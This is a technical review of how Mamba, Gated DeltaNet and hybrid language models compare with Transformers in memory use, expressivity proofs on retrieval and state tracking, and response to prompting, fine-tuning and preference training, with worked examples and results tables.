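# Do state space and linear recurrent language models respond to prompting, fine-tuning and preference training as Transformers do?

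## Attention, recurrent state, and the methods used to adapt a trained model

A language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Most well-known language models are Transformers, a 2017 design built around an operation called attention. Developers first pretrain a model on a large body of text and then adapt it. They write prompts for it, train it further on examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people prefer, and compress it to run on cheaper hardware.

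State space models (SSMs) such as Mamba, and other linear recurrent models such as RWKV and Gated DeltaNet, have become common since 2023. They have a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, which they update at every token, and they keep no separate record of each earlier token. Many recent models mix recurrent layers with attention layers. Whether the usual adaptation methods carry over to such models depends in part on what each kind of layer stores.

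### Attention and its cache

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, defines attention as a function from a query and a set of key-value pairs to an output. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current query with every key, divides by the square root of the key length d, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

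Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

To generate each token, an attention model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These are kept in a key-value cache, which grows by one key and one value per attention head with every token. The number of comparisons per token grows too, so the total work rises with the square of the text length. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, attribute both the strength and the cost of attention to the fact that it does not compress its context. The keys and values for an instruction at the top of a prompt remain unchanged in the cache ten thousand tokens later, although the model may give them little weight.

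Two common variants of attention reduce the size of the cache. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, which shrinks the cache by a constant factor. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to the most recent few thousand tokens, so the cache stops growing once the window is full.

### The recurrent update

A Mamba layer replaces the cache with a state h. At token t it computes

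hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

where x is the input and y the output. Ā sets how much of the old state survives, B̄ how the new input enters, and C how the layer reads the state out. The update is linear in the state: no nonlinear function stands between hₜ₋₁ and hₜ. That allows training hardware to process a whole sequence in parallel, which older recurrent networks did not permit.

SSMs before Mamba applied the same A, B and C to every token. A filler word and a person's name then enter the memory by the same rule and fade at the same rate. Gu and Dao made the parameters depend on the input, a change they call selection. A Mamba layer computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current token. A itself stays a fixed learned parameter, but it acts only through Ā = exp(ΔA), so a varying Δ is enough to make the decay vary as well. A large Δ clears the state and writes the current input; a small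 Δ preserves the state and ignores the input. With a one-dimensional state (and A = −1, B = 1) the update reduces to a simple gate,

hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜxₜ

with gₜ between 0 and 1 and computed from xₜ.

Gu and Dao tested the selective SSM layer on selective copying, a synthetic task in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. In a network without gates, replacing the older SSM layer with the selective one raised accuracy from 18.3% to 97.0%. In the Mamba block, the same change raised it from 56.4% to 99.8%.

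Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024) presented in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplifies Ā to one number, so that each head's entire state fades at a single rate. This gives up a little flexibility. In exchange the core layer runs two to eight times as fast in training, and the state can be eight times as large as Mamba's or more. It also makes the kinship with attention visible. Treat the input x as a value v, B as a key k and C as a query q, write the state as a matrix S, and the layer becomes

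Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ,  oₜ = Sₜqₜ

with αₜ between 0 and 1. With α fixed at 1 this is linear attention, an older method that drops the softmax. Dao and Gu showed that the recurrence gives the same outputs as a form of attention without softmax, in which a mask scales down the contribution of distant tokens. The line has continued since: *Mamba-3* (2026) adds complex-valued state transitions and a more powerful recurrence.

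### Erasing before writing

In this notation the state works like a lookup table. Adding vkᵀ stores the value v under the key k, and multiplying the state by a query that matches k reads the value back. Mamba-2 has only one way to forget, which is to fade every entry at once. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined that decay with a much older idea, the delta rule, which replaces a single entry. Their gated delta rule is

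Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The product Sₜ₋₁kₜ is what the state currently stores under the key kₜ. The term in parentheses removes a fraction βₜ of it, and the last term writes the same fraction of the new value. The decay αₜ applies to the whole state, so the layer can also clear its memory quickly when the subject changes. The layer computes αₜ and βₜ from the current token, and both lie between 0 and 1.

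For example, if keys have two dimensions and values have one, the state S is a row of two numbers. The state S = (5, 3) stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 3 under the key (0, 1). A new token arrives with the key (1, 0) and the value 9. In this example, α = 1 and β = 1, which is the upper limit of β's range.

- Read the old value: S·k = 5.
- Erase it: (5, 3) − 5·(1, 0) = (0, 3).
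- Write the new one: (0, 3) + 9·(1, 0) = (9, 3).

The first entry is now 9 and the second is unchanged. With β = 0.5, the first entry would move only halfway, to 7. The Mamba-2 rule with α = 1 adds the new value without erasing the old one and gives (14, 3), so a later query for the first key returns 14. Decay does not fix this, because it shrinks both entries. With α = 0.5, the state becomes (11.5, 1.5), so the first entry is still wrong and the second has lost half its value. Only α = 0 gives 9 in the first entry, but it also erases the 3.

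The example worked because the two keys are at right angles. Suppose instead that the new token's key is (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with both. The state holds 5·0.6 + 3·0.8 = 5.4 under that key. Erasing 5.4 and writing 9 changes the state to (7.16, 5.88). A query with the new key correctly returns 9, but the first key now returns 7.16 instead of 5, and the second returns 5.88 instead of 3. A state with two-dimensional keys can hold only two entries that do not interfere with each other, and real layers have the same limit with more dimensions.

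### How much memory each layer needs

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives sizes for layers of comparable models. The team, centred on the Allen Institute for AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid that closely follows the team's earlier Transformer, Olmo 3, but replaces three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The sizes below are for one layer after 32K tokens, with each number stored in 16 bits.

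| Layer | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head attention, 32 key-value heads | Keys and values of all tokens | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 key-value heads | Keys and values of all tokens, shared among query heads | 128 MiB |
| Sliding-window attention, 8 key-value heads | Keys and values of the last 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet, 30 heads | One 192 × 96 matrix per head | 1.05 MiB |

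For each token, the multi-head attention layer stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each in each of its 32 heads. That makes 8,192 numbers per token, or about 268 million after 32,768 tokens. The Gated DeltaNet layer stores 30 × 192 × 96 = 552,960 numbers at any length. The attention cache is therefore larger than the recurrent state from 68 tokens onward, and 485 times as large at 32,768 tokens.

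For a whole model, the gap in memory use depends on model size and context length. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (Bae, Acun and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache of 256 MiB for a 1-billion-parameter Transformer at 8K tokens of context, compared with 13.4 MiB for a Mamba model. A hybrid falls between the two, and its memory use still grows with context length. Four layers in Olmo Hybrid's proportions (three recurrent, one attention) need about 515 MiB at 32K tokens, compared with 2,048 MiB for four full multi-head attention layers. The actual saving over Olmo 3 is smaller because the layers that Gated DeltaNet replaced used sliding-window attention.

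Recurrent states also differ a good deal between models. In the original Mamba, each input channel has a small state, typically 16 numbers that evolve independently. In *S₀ Tuning*, Young (2026) counts about 524,000 state entries, arranged as full matrices, in one Gated DeltaNet layer of Qwen3.5-4B. Young suggests that this difference in structure affects which adaptation methods work. A result for the first Mamba models is therefore weak evidence about a Gated DeltaNet model, even though both belong to the same family.

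### Pure models and two kinds of hybrid

A pure recurrent model has no attention layers, so everything it retains from a prompt has to be in its recurrent states, apart from a few recent tokens that some designs hold in a short convolution.

Hybrids come in two layouts. A sequential hybrid stacks layers that each use one mechanism. The small Qwen3.5 model described in *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) has 24 layers, 18 with Gated DeltaNet and 6 with full attention. A parallel hybrid runs both mechanisms on the same input and combines their outputs. In the 521-million-parameter Falcon model examined in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), each of the 36 blocks contains a Mamba-2 path and an attention path. Accounts differ on how the Falcon-H1 design combines the two outputs. *Component-Aware Self-Speculative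 Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* describes them as added, while Merrill and colleagues describe them as joined end to end.

The layout of a hybrid affects what its Mamba and attention layers learn. In *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 17 models from scratch under one setup, most with about 430 million parameters, on 100 billion tokens. The outputs of the two kinds of layer became very similar in sequential hybrids and stayed more distinct in parallel ones. Sequential hybrids recalled information better from shorter contexts, while parallel hybrids did better with longer ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that separate representations help with long texts, but this is a hypothesis. Their attention layers had a window of 2,000 tokens, so the results may differ with full attention.

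The type of attention a hybrid uses affects how its results should be interpreted. A hybrid with full attention can look up the exact tokens of an instruction at any distance. If the attention layers have only a sliding window, text older than the window can affect the output only through what the layers have already passed forward, much as in a pure recurrent model. When prompting or fine-tuning works on a hybrid, the attention layers may be responsible for most of the effect, so the result is weak evidence about pure recurrent models.

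### The adaptation methods

Prompting steers a model through the text that comes before its answer, without changing its weights. In-context learning is prompting with worked examples, known as shots, from which the model learns the task. Both depend on the model still having access to the relevant part of the prompt when it writes the answer.

Post-training is all training after pretraining. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows its effect with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, gave the right name and then continued with unrelated scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

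Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is usually the first stage. Developers train the model to predict good answers to a large set of instructions, one token at a time, as in pretraining but on chosen data. The model learns the question-and-answer format this way.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Lambert points out that this training signal applies to a whole response and includes examples of what to avoid, whereas instruction tuning only supplies tokens to imitate.

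Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model and without sampling new answers during training. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards replaces human preference with a test that a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. It is the newest of these stages, and developers rely on it for reasoning models. The model must generate very large numbers of long answers, and a small memory should help most with this.

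LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer parameters. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. (These matrices are unrelated to the A and B of a state space model.) For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, developers can add BA to W so that the model runs at its original speed.

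Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, for instance 4 or 8 instead of 16, to save memory and time. Developers can apply it to the weights, the intermediate activations, or the information the model keeps about the text. A Transformer keeps this information in a cache, whose entries don't change once written. A recurrent layer keeps it in a state that the layer rewrites at each token, so a rounding error at one step carries into the next.

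Two further methods act more directly on a model's internals. Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. Initial-state tuning applies only to recurrent layers. The state normally starts at zero, but Young trains its starting value and keeps all the weights frozen.

### Why it matters whether these methods carry over

Developers use prompting, fine-tuning and preference training to shape a model after pretraining and to correct it when it behaves badly. An early and popular use of RLHF, a form of preference training, was to make models helpful and harmless. Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from Transformers. Hu and colleagues tested LoRA, a fine-tuning method, on four Transformer families (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3). They adapted only the attention weights, though they noted that the principle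 applies to any dense layer. A pure Mamba model has no attention weights, so anyone applying LoRA to it has to choose other weights to adapt.

*Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) found that little work had examined how well Mamba responds to standard fine-tuning methods. The official Mamba code at the time came with a warning against training in reduced precision, because small errors might build up in the recurrence. Two years later, Merrill and colleagues still described the post-training of hybrids as "in its infancy", and they had not yet studied how the change of architecture affects a model's safety.

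Methods for adapting Transformers will probably not all work equally well on state space and linear recurrent models. The formulas for instruction tuning, DPO and RLHF need only token probabilities from the model, which any language model supplies. LoRA needs weight matrices, which every architecture has, but the best ones to adapt may differ. Prompting is more likely to be affected, because a pure recurrent model can use only what its state has retained of the prompt. Quantizing the state is also riskier, because errors at one step feed into the next. Only experiments can show whether these problems occur.

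### Three meanings of "it still works"

The claim that a method carries over to a new architecture can mean different things. The weakest version is that training does not break down and behaviour moves in the intended direction, which a single successful run establishes.

A stronger claim is that a recurrent or hybrid model gains as much from the method as a Transformer does. Testing this requires models that share their data, size and training but differ in architecture. Each model must be scored both before and after the method is applied, because a hybrid that ends ahead of a Transformer may have started ahead.

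The third claim is that the recipe works unchanged, with the same data, learning rates, choice of layers and software settings. This claim matters most to a developer considering a switch, because retuning each part takes time and can go wrong unnoticed.

Olmo Hybrid shows that a post-training recipe can work on a new architecture without giving equal results or transferring unchanged. The team applied part of the Olmo 3 post-training recipe to the hybrid and got a usable assistant, which did better than Olmo 3 on tests of knowledge but worse on extended reasoning. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, an account of the work by the team's post-training lead, reports that test scores fell steeply unless the team switched off certain optimizations in the software that runs the model. Earlier recipes had worked on each new Olmo model with little or no change.

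It is unclear why the hybrid is weaker at reasoning. The best guess in Interconnects is that much of the training data consists of answers written by stronger models, and that a base model with a different architecture may learn better from different teachers. If so, new data would close the gap, and the hybrid would pass the second test but fail the third. A lower score under a borrowed recipe doesn't show whether the architecture gains less from the method or the recipe has had years of tuning on Transformers and none on the model being tested.

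## What proofs say about models with a fixed-size memory

A proof that an architecture cannot do something covers every setting of the weights, so it rules out the data and the training recipe as the cause. If no weights let a recurrent model quote from a very long prompt, neither fine-tuning nor preference training can teach it to. Such proofs exist for two abilities that prompts often require: retrieving a piece of earlier text, and tracking something that changes as the text goes on.

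### Copying and retrieval

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved the simplest limit. Its theorem covers any model that reads one token at a time, keeps a state with a finite number of possible values, and computes its output from that state. This includes Mamba, RWKV and older recurrent networks. The model reads a random string of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, then a signal to copy, and must reproduce the string.

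Once the signal arrives, the state alone determines everything the model writes. A state of b bits has 2ᵇ possible values, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different outputs. There are Vⁿ possible strings of n tokens, so the model copies at most a fraction 2ᵇ / Vⁿ of them correctly. Storing an arbitrary string takes n log₂ V bits. If the state is more than one bit short of that, the model fails on more than half of all strings. The proof allows unlimited weights and computation per token, so a larger network with a state of the same size has the same limit.

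A Transformer avoids the limit because its cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer Transformer that takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the input, and outputs the token that came next there. It can go wrong only when that sequence occurs more than once in the input.

Few prompts ask for a complete copy, but *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves a similar limit for questions with a one-token answer, such as which token stood at position 40 or which token followed a given one. In the proof, one person runs the model on the text and passes only the final state to a second person, who knows the question, feeds it in and reads off the answer. The second person could have asked about any position, so the state has to contain the whole text.

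Writing out intermediate steps before answering, known as chain of thought, does not help, because the model generates those steps from the same state and cannot recover what the state has lost. Any recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than the text fails at such questions once the text is long enough, while a Transformer of constant size can answer them. Neither this result nor the copying bound depends on an unproved conjecture.

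Some tasks require retrieval without appearing to, such as reading a list of connections between points and deciding whether the network is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. Wen and colleagues showed how to encode a string of bits in the connections so that the answer depends on whether two neighbouring bits differ. A model that could solve every such problem could therefore tell whether any two neighbouring bits in the string differ, so the same memory limit applies.

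### The count for a real model

Storing a random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a text of 65,536 such tokens takes about 1.1 million bits. The state of one Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid holds 552,960 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8.8 million bits, about eight times as much. By this count, one layer could store about 530,000 tokens, and the model has many such layers. A 500-token instruction takes about 8,300 bits, less than a thousandth of one layer's state. Ordinary text needs fewer bits than random tokens because it compresses well.

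Jelassi and colleagues found that pretrained Mamba models copied text far worse than smaller Transformers, even where the Mamba state had enough bits to hold the passage. The bound therefore does not explain why recurrent models lose information at ordinary lengths. This loss has at least three other possible causes.

One is how the layer stores information. The count includes every bit pattern of the state as a usable message, but a head with keys of length 96 can hold only 96 entries without interference. Thirty heads give 2,880 such entries per layer if no two heads store the same thing. Each entry holds 192 numbers, or 3,072 bits, but 17 bits are enough to identify a token. Most of the 8.8 million bits are therefore precision that a lookup does not need. A layer can store more than 2,880 entries, but each reading then returns a mixture of values, and later layers have to identify the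 correct one.

The position of the question also matters, because a recurrent layer can't use a question to select what to store from text that came before it. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 30 tokens to look up a short key and report what followed it. When the key came after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came first, Mamba was perfect on longer strings too, because it only had to store the key and detect a match. A question should therefore be much easier for a recurrent model when it comes before a long document than when it comes after.

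The third possible cause is training. Jelassi and colleagues also trained Mamba and Transformer models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of random letters. The Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. Mamba learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly, but its accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer. Lack of memory cannot explain this, because a thousand random letters take about 4,700 bits, and ten Mamba channels of 16 numbers each hold 5,120 bits at 32-bit precision.

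### How attention or search restores retrieval

Wen and colleagues proved that either of two additions removes the retrieval limit. With the first, the model writes a search pattern, and a program runs it over the prompt and inserts the match into the text. The second is a single attention layer on top of the recurrent layers. With either addition and a chain of thought, a linear recurrent model can carry out any polynomial-time computation using a state that grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

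The search tool must do more than report which token followed a given one, since that is useless on a text where every second token is the same symbol. Wen and colleagues do not present the search method as practical, because no training data exists for it. The attention layer is easier to adopt. In their tests on the tree problem, with models of 0.5 to 2 million parameters, Mamba with a chain of thought got sharply worse as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes. Mamba with one added attention layer did about as well as a Transformer.

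The theorems therefore put no comparable limit on a hybrid with full attention. If a hybrid's attention layers use only a sliding window, the counting argument still applies to the recurrent state and the window's cache combined.

### Keeping track of changes

Suppose a text describes five cups, one with a ball under it, and a long series of swaps, starting with cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. To find the ball at the end, the reader has to apply the swaps in order. Researchers call this state tracking. A reader also needs it to follow a program that reassigns its variables or a story in which characters pass objects around.

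Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that although Mamba and its predecessor S4 update a memory at every token, they have nearly the same limits on such problems as Transformers. This is because Mamba's decay matrix Ā is diagonal, so each number in the state only gets multiplied by other numbers. Unlike the result of several swaps, the product of several numbers does not depend on their order, so a shallow circuit can compute all these products in parallel.

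S4 and Mamba models with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Transformers with a fixed number of layers have the same limit. Tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The proof that Mamba cannot do this tracking depends on that conjecture. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that compute with much higher numerical precision, under the same assumption.

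A simpler case needs no conjecture. Parity asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, which is like following a light switch through a series of flips. One number is enough to track it:

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b, with a = 1 and b = 0 for a zero, and a = −1 and b = 1 for a one.

If h starts at 0, the first 1 in the input changes h to 1, the next 1 changes it back to 0, and zeros leave it unchanged. This solution needs a negative a, but Mamba's decay factors always lie between 0 and 1.

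Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, showed that no linear recurrent model with finite precision can solve parity at all lengths if every eigenvalue of its update matrices is real and non-negative. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales vectors along certain directions, and a negative eigenvalue also reverses them. Without that reversal, the model's state on a long run of ones either settles or keeps growing in one direction. At finite precision, its output eventually stops changing, although the correct answer keeps alternating.

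The original delta rule has the same restriction. The matrix I − βkkᵀ scales the direction of the key by 1 − β, which lies between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues replaced β with 2β, so the factor ranges from −1 to 1. For example, with a state of (5, 3), a key of (1, −1)/√2, β = 1 and nothing new to write, the original rule erases the difference between the two entries and gives (4, 4). The modified rule subtracts twice as much and gives (3, 5), swapping the entries.

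Grazzi and colleagues then trained small models with both versions. The table gives accuracy on sequences longer than those in training, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Model | Eigenvalue range | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | – | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
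| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Mamba gained less on arithmetic because its matrices are still diagonal. Grazzi and colleagues proved that models with real diagonal matrices cannot count modulo three, whatever the signs of the entries. DeltaNet's matrices mix the entries of the state, and a model that uses products of enough such matrices can recognise any regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise.

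Only some Gated DeltaNet models have this ability. Olmo Hybrid uses the wider range, but Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 do not, according to Merrill and colleagues, who built Olmo Hybrid.

### What hybrids can express that neither component can

Attention layers can retrieve information from the context, and Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues can track changes. The Olmo Hybrid paper uses a task called state-based recall to show that some problems need both abilities. In this task, a program defines a long list of bits and five variables that each hold a position in the list, then swaps the variables' values many times. The model must output the bit at the position the first variable now holds.

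A hybrid can solve this with the two kinds of layer in either order. The recurrent layers can follow the swaps, and attention can then look up the bit at the final position. Or attention can first fetch the bits at all five positions, and the recurrent layers can then apply the swaps to them. The theorem shows unconditionally that a pure recurrent model fails once the list is too long to fit in its state. It also shows that a pure Transformer fails because it cannot follow the swaps, but this result assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

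Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on these tasks:

- **Tracking alone:** the Transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the pure recurrent model and the hybrid stayed near perfect. Without negative eigenvalues, the recurrent model scored 22% after 128 swaps, where guessing gives 20%.
- **Recall alone:** the Transformer and the hybrid had almost no errors. The recurrent model scored 68% on a list of 128 bits, where guessing gives 50%. Eight 16-bit numbers could store that list, so this is another failure that the counting bound does not explain.
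- **Both together:** only the hybrid with negative eigenvalues stayed essentially perfect. Without them, the hybrid fell to 57% on the hardest setting.

More broadly, the team proved that hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹, including evaluating nested logical formulas, when enough blank tokens are added to the end of the prompt. These tokens give a model more room to compute. Transformers with blank tokens remain within TC⁰.

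*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a separation between hybrid and pure models without relying on an unproven conjecture. The model reads n bits and then a position j. It must answer yes if bit j is a one or the whole string has an odd number of ones, but not both. For the string 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the number of ones is odd, so the answer is yes. A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without writing any intermediate steps. A pure attention model has to write intermediate steps first, and their number grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the prompt length. A pure Gated DeltaNet model needs a state of at least n − 1 bits, however many steps it writes.

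Instead of relying on the conjecture, Steifer assumes that the model stores every number in a fixed number of bits, however long the prompt is. Real models do this, whereas the Olmo Hybrid proof lets precision grow slowly with prompt length. The attention half of the result then follows from a classical theorem that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity at any reasonable size.

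Steifer writes each bit as two tokens so that a Gated DeltaNet layer without negative eigenvalues can track parity. This is hard to reconcile with Grazzi and colleagues, who showed that the product of two such updates has no negative eigenvalue either. Presumably the two proofs treat the rounding of the state differently. If so, the construction shows what is possible under one rounding convention, and a trained Qwen model may well not work that way. The lower bounds for pure models do not depend on this construction.

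### Learning a rule from examples

In-context learning may need far less memory than retrieval. If the examples in a prompt all follow one rule, the model can extract the rule and discard the examples. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) proves that a simplified Mamba can do this for one family of rules.

Each example in their prompts is a pair (x, y). The input x is a vector of d random numbers from a normal distribution, and the label is

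y = g(β·x) + noise

where g is a fixed polynomial. The label depends on x only through one direction, β. Every prompt has a new β, but all of them lie in the same unknown set of r coordinates, where r can be much smaller than d. The model has to find those r coordinates in pretraining and the particular β from the prompt.

The model's prediction error approaches the noise level with a number of prompt examples that grows roughly as r³, or as r⁶ if g is symmetric about zero. This number does not depend on d, and the exponent does not grow with the degree of g. Earlier work proved a comparable rate for Transformers with softmax attention and a worse one for linear attention, where the exponent does grow with the degree. These results do not show which architecture is better, because they give numbers of examples that are enough, and a model might manage with fewer.

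Mamba differs from linear attention here because of its gate. For each example, both kinds of layer multiply the label by features of the input (here its coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products), then sum the results over the prompt. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, this sum averages out to zero and contains no information about β. Mamba's gate multiplies each example's contribution by a factor that depends nonlinearly on the label y, so the average is no longer zero and points towards β. The layer needs only one running sum per feature, which for d = 32 is 561 numbers, however many examples the prompt contains.

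The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The model has one Mamba layer followed by a small feed-forward network.
- The inputs arrive already expanded into products of up to two coordinates.
- The gate's weights are fixed in advance and respond only to the label.
- Pretraining takes a single gradient step on the Mamba layer and then fits the output weights of the feed-forward network.
- The layer forgets almost nothing over the length of the prompt.

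The last assumption removes the main difficulty of a real recurrent layer, which is that it has to discard stored information to make room for more. Oh and colleagues checked the prediction on a standard 12-layer Mamba and a 6-layer GPT-2 of similar size. The two models had similar errors, and both beat a conventional regression method that was given the indices of the r relevant coordinates. When each pretraining prompt contained 16 examples instead of 64, GPT-2 did much worse, while Mamba's performance hardly changed.

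### What a model can express and what training finds

Impossibility results apply to trained models because they hold for all weights. Possibility results show only that suitable weights exist, often by constructing them by hand, and training may never find them. Wen and colleagues state that they did not analyse training. When Grazzi and colleagues tested models on tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, every model failed before the sequences reached 30 steps, even though training had used sequences of 32. The Olmo Hybrid team obtained its near-perfect tracking scores with training examples that showed the intermediate values of variables as well as the final answers.

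Models can also fail at problems that no theorem rules out. In *The Illusion of State*, Merrill and colleagues found that Transformers and SSMs did worse than older recurrent networks on tracking problems easier than the five-object case, even though they may in principle be able to solve some of them.

It is also unclear how much these abilities matter for ordinary text. The Olmo Hybrid team argues that language modelling consists of many small tasks, and that an architecture that can express more of them learns more from each token. In matched training runs of up to about 1 billion parameters, Merrill and colleagues found that the hybrid used data more efficiently than the Transformer. This fits the argument, but a hybrid differs from a Transformer in many other ways, which might also explain the result.

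Grazzi and colleagues ran a narrower comparison, changing only the eigenvalue range. At 1.3 billion parameters, the DeltaNet model with the wider range predicted code and mathematics better but averaged slightly lower on standard benchmarks (52.4 against 53.1). The wider range made Mamba worse at predicting text. They suggest that the DeltaNet model may have needed more than its 100 billion tokens of training to benefit. They also suspect a trade-off between tracking changes and recalling facts, but nobody has proved this yet.

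For prompting, the memory bounds matter most when a model has to use arbitrary details from a very long text. A short instruction requires far less memory than these bounds allow. None of these theorems shows whether a pure recurrent model will still follow that instruction ten thousand tokens later, because that depends on what its gates have learned to preserve.

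## Small models trained from scratch to learn from examples

Proofs show which in-context tasks a recurrent model could solve, but not which ones it learns in practice. To find out, several groups trained small models from scratch on synthetic tasks, starting in 2023. They mainly wanted to know whether in-context learning needs attention. The tasks use random functions, so no model can answer from facts it picked up in pretraining.

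### One model, many random functions

Most of these experiments follow a protocol that Garg and colleagues introduced for Transformers in 2022. For each training prompt, a program draws a new random function, computes its value at random inputs and lists the input-output pairs. The model predicts each output from its input and the pairs before it. At test time, the weights are frozen and the function is new.

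In linear regression, the function is y = w·x with a random weight vector w. Suppose that inputs have two dimensions and the hidden w is (2, −1). The prompt might be:

x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 2

x₂ = (1, 1), y₂ = 1

x₃ = (3, 2), y₃ = ?

The first pair shows that the first entry of w is 2 but leaves the second unknown. The best guess for the second is then 0, its average over all functions, which gives y₃ = 6. The second pair gives 2 + w₂ = 1, so w₂ = −1 and y₃ = 3·2 − 2·1 = 4. A model that has learned to learn from examples makes this correction as it processes them. The experiments usually use 20 dimensions, so 20 examples determine w exactly. Least squares, the standard statistical method, is the benchmark.

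Running totals are enough for this task, as in Oh and colleagues' proof. With 20 dimensions, least squares needs 230 totals, which sum the products of input coordinates with each other and with the output.

A good score shows that the architecture can be trained to learn from examples, because the model has learned a procedure that works on functions it was not trained on. However, each model trains on a single family of functions and no text, so the score does not directly show whether a language model with the same layers will follow written instructions. A bad score is harder to interpret, because either the architecture or the training could be the cause.

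### Regression, parity and retrieval

*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) compared Mamba with GPT-2-style Transformers at four sizes, from about 0.4 million to 90 million parameters. Most models trained for 500,000 steps, with 64 prompts per step. The paper also introduced MambaFormer, a hybrid that alternates attention with Mamba blocks.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba | MambaFormer |
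|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Level with the best | Level with the best | Level with the best |
| Linear regression, 3 of 20 weights non-zero | Level with the best | Level with the best | Level with the best |
| Two-layer neural network | Level with the best | Level with the best | Level with the best |
| Decision tree of depth 4 | Level with the best | Behind | Level with the best |
| Regression, half the pairs replaced by varying outliers | Level with the best | Behind | Level with the best |
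| Regression, 90% of pairs replaced by one fixed dummy | Behind | Level with the best | Level with the best |
| Sparse parity | Fails | Level with the best | Level with the best |
| Vector retrieval | Level with the best | Fails | Level with the best |

In sparse parity, each input is a list of ten numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. The model has to work out from the examples which two. A two-layer Mamba learned to do this, but the Transformer stayed at chance even with 24 layers, a width of 768 and a million training steps. A version of Mamba without selection also succeeded, so the ability to choose what to store does not explain the result. A Transformer with a single Mamba block in front of it learned the task almost as efficiently as Mamba did. Park and colleagues suspect that Mamba's short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, is responsible.

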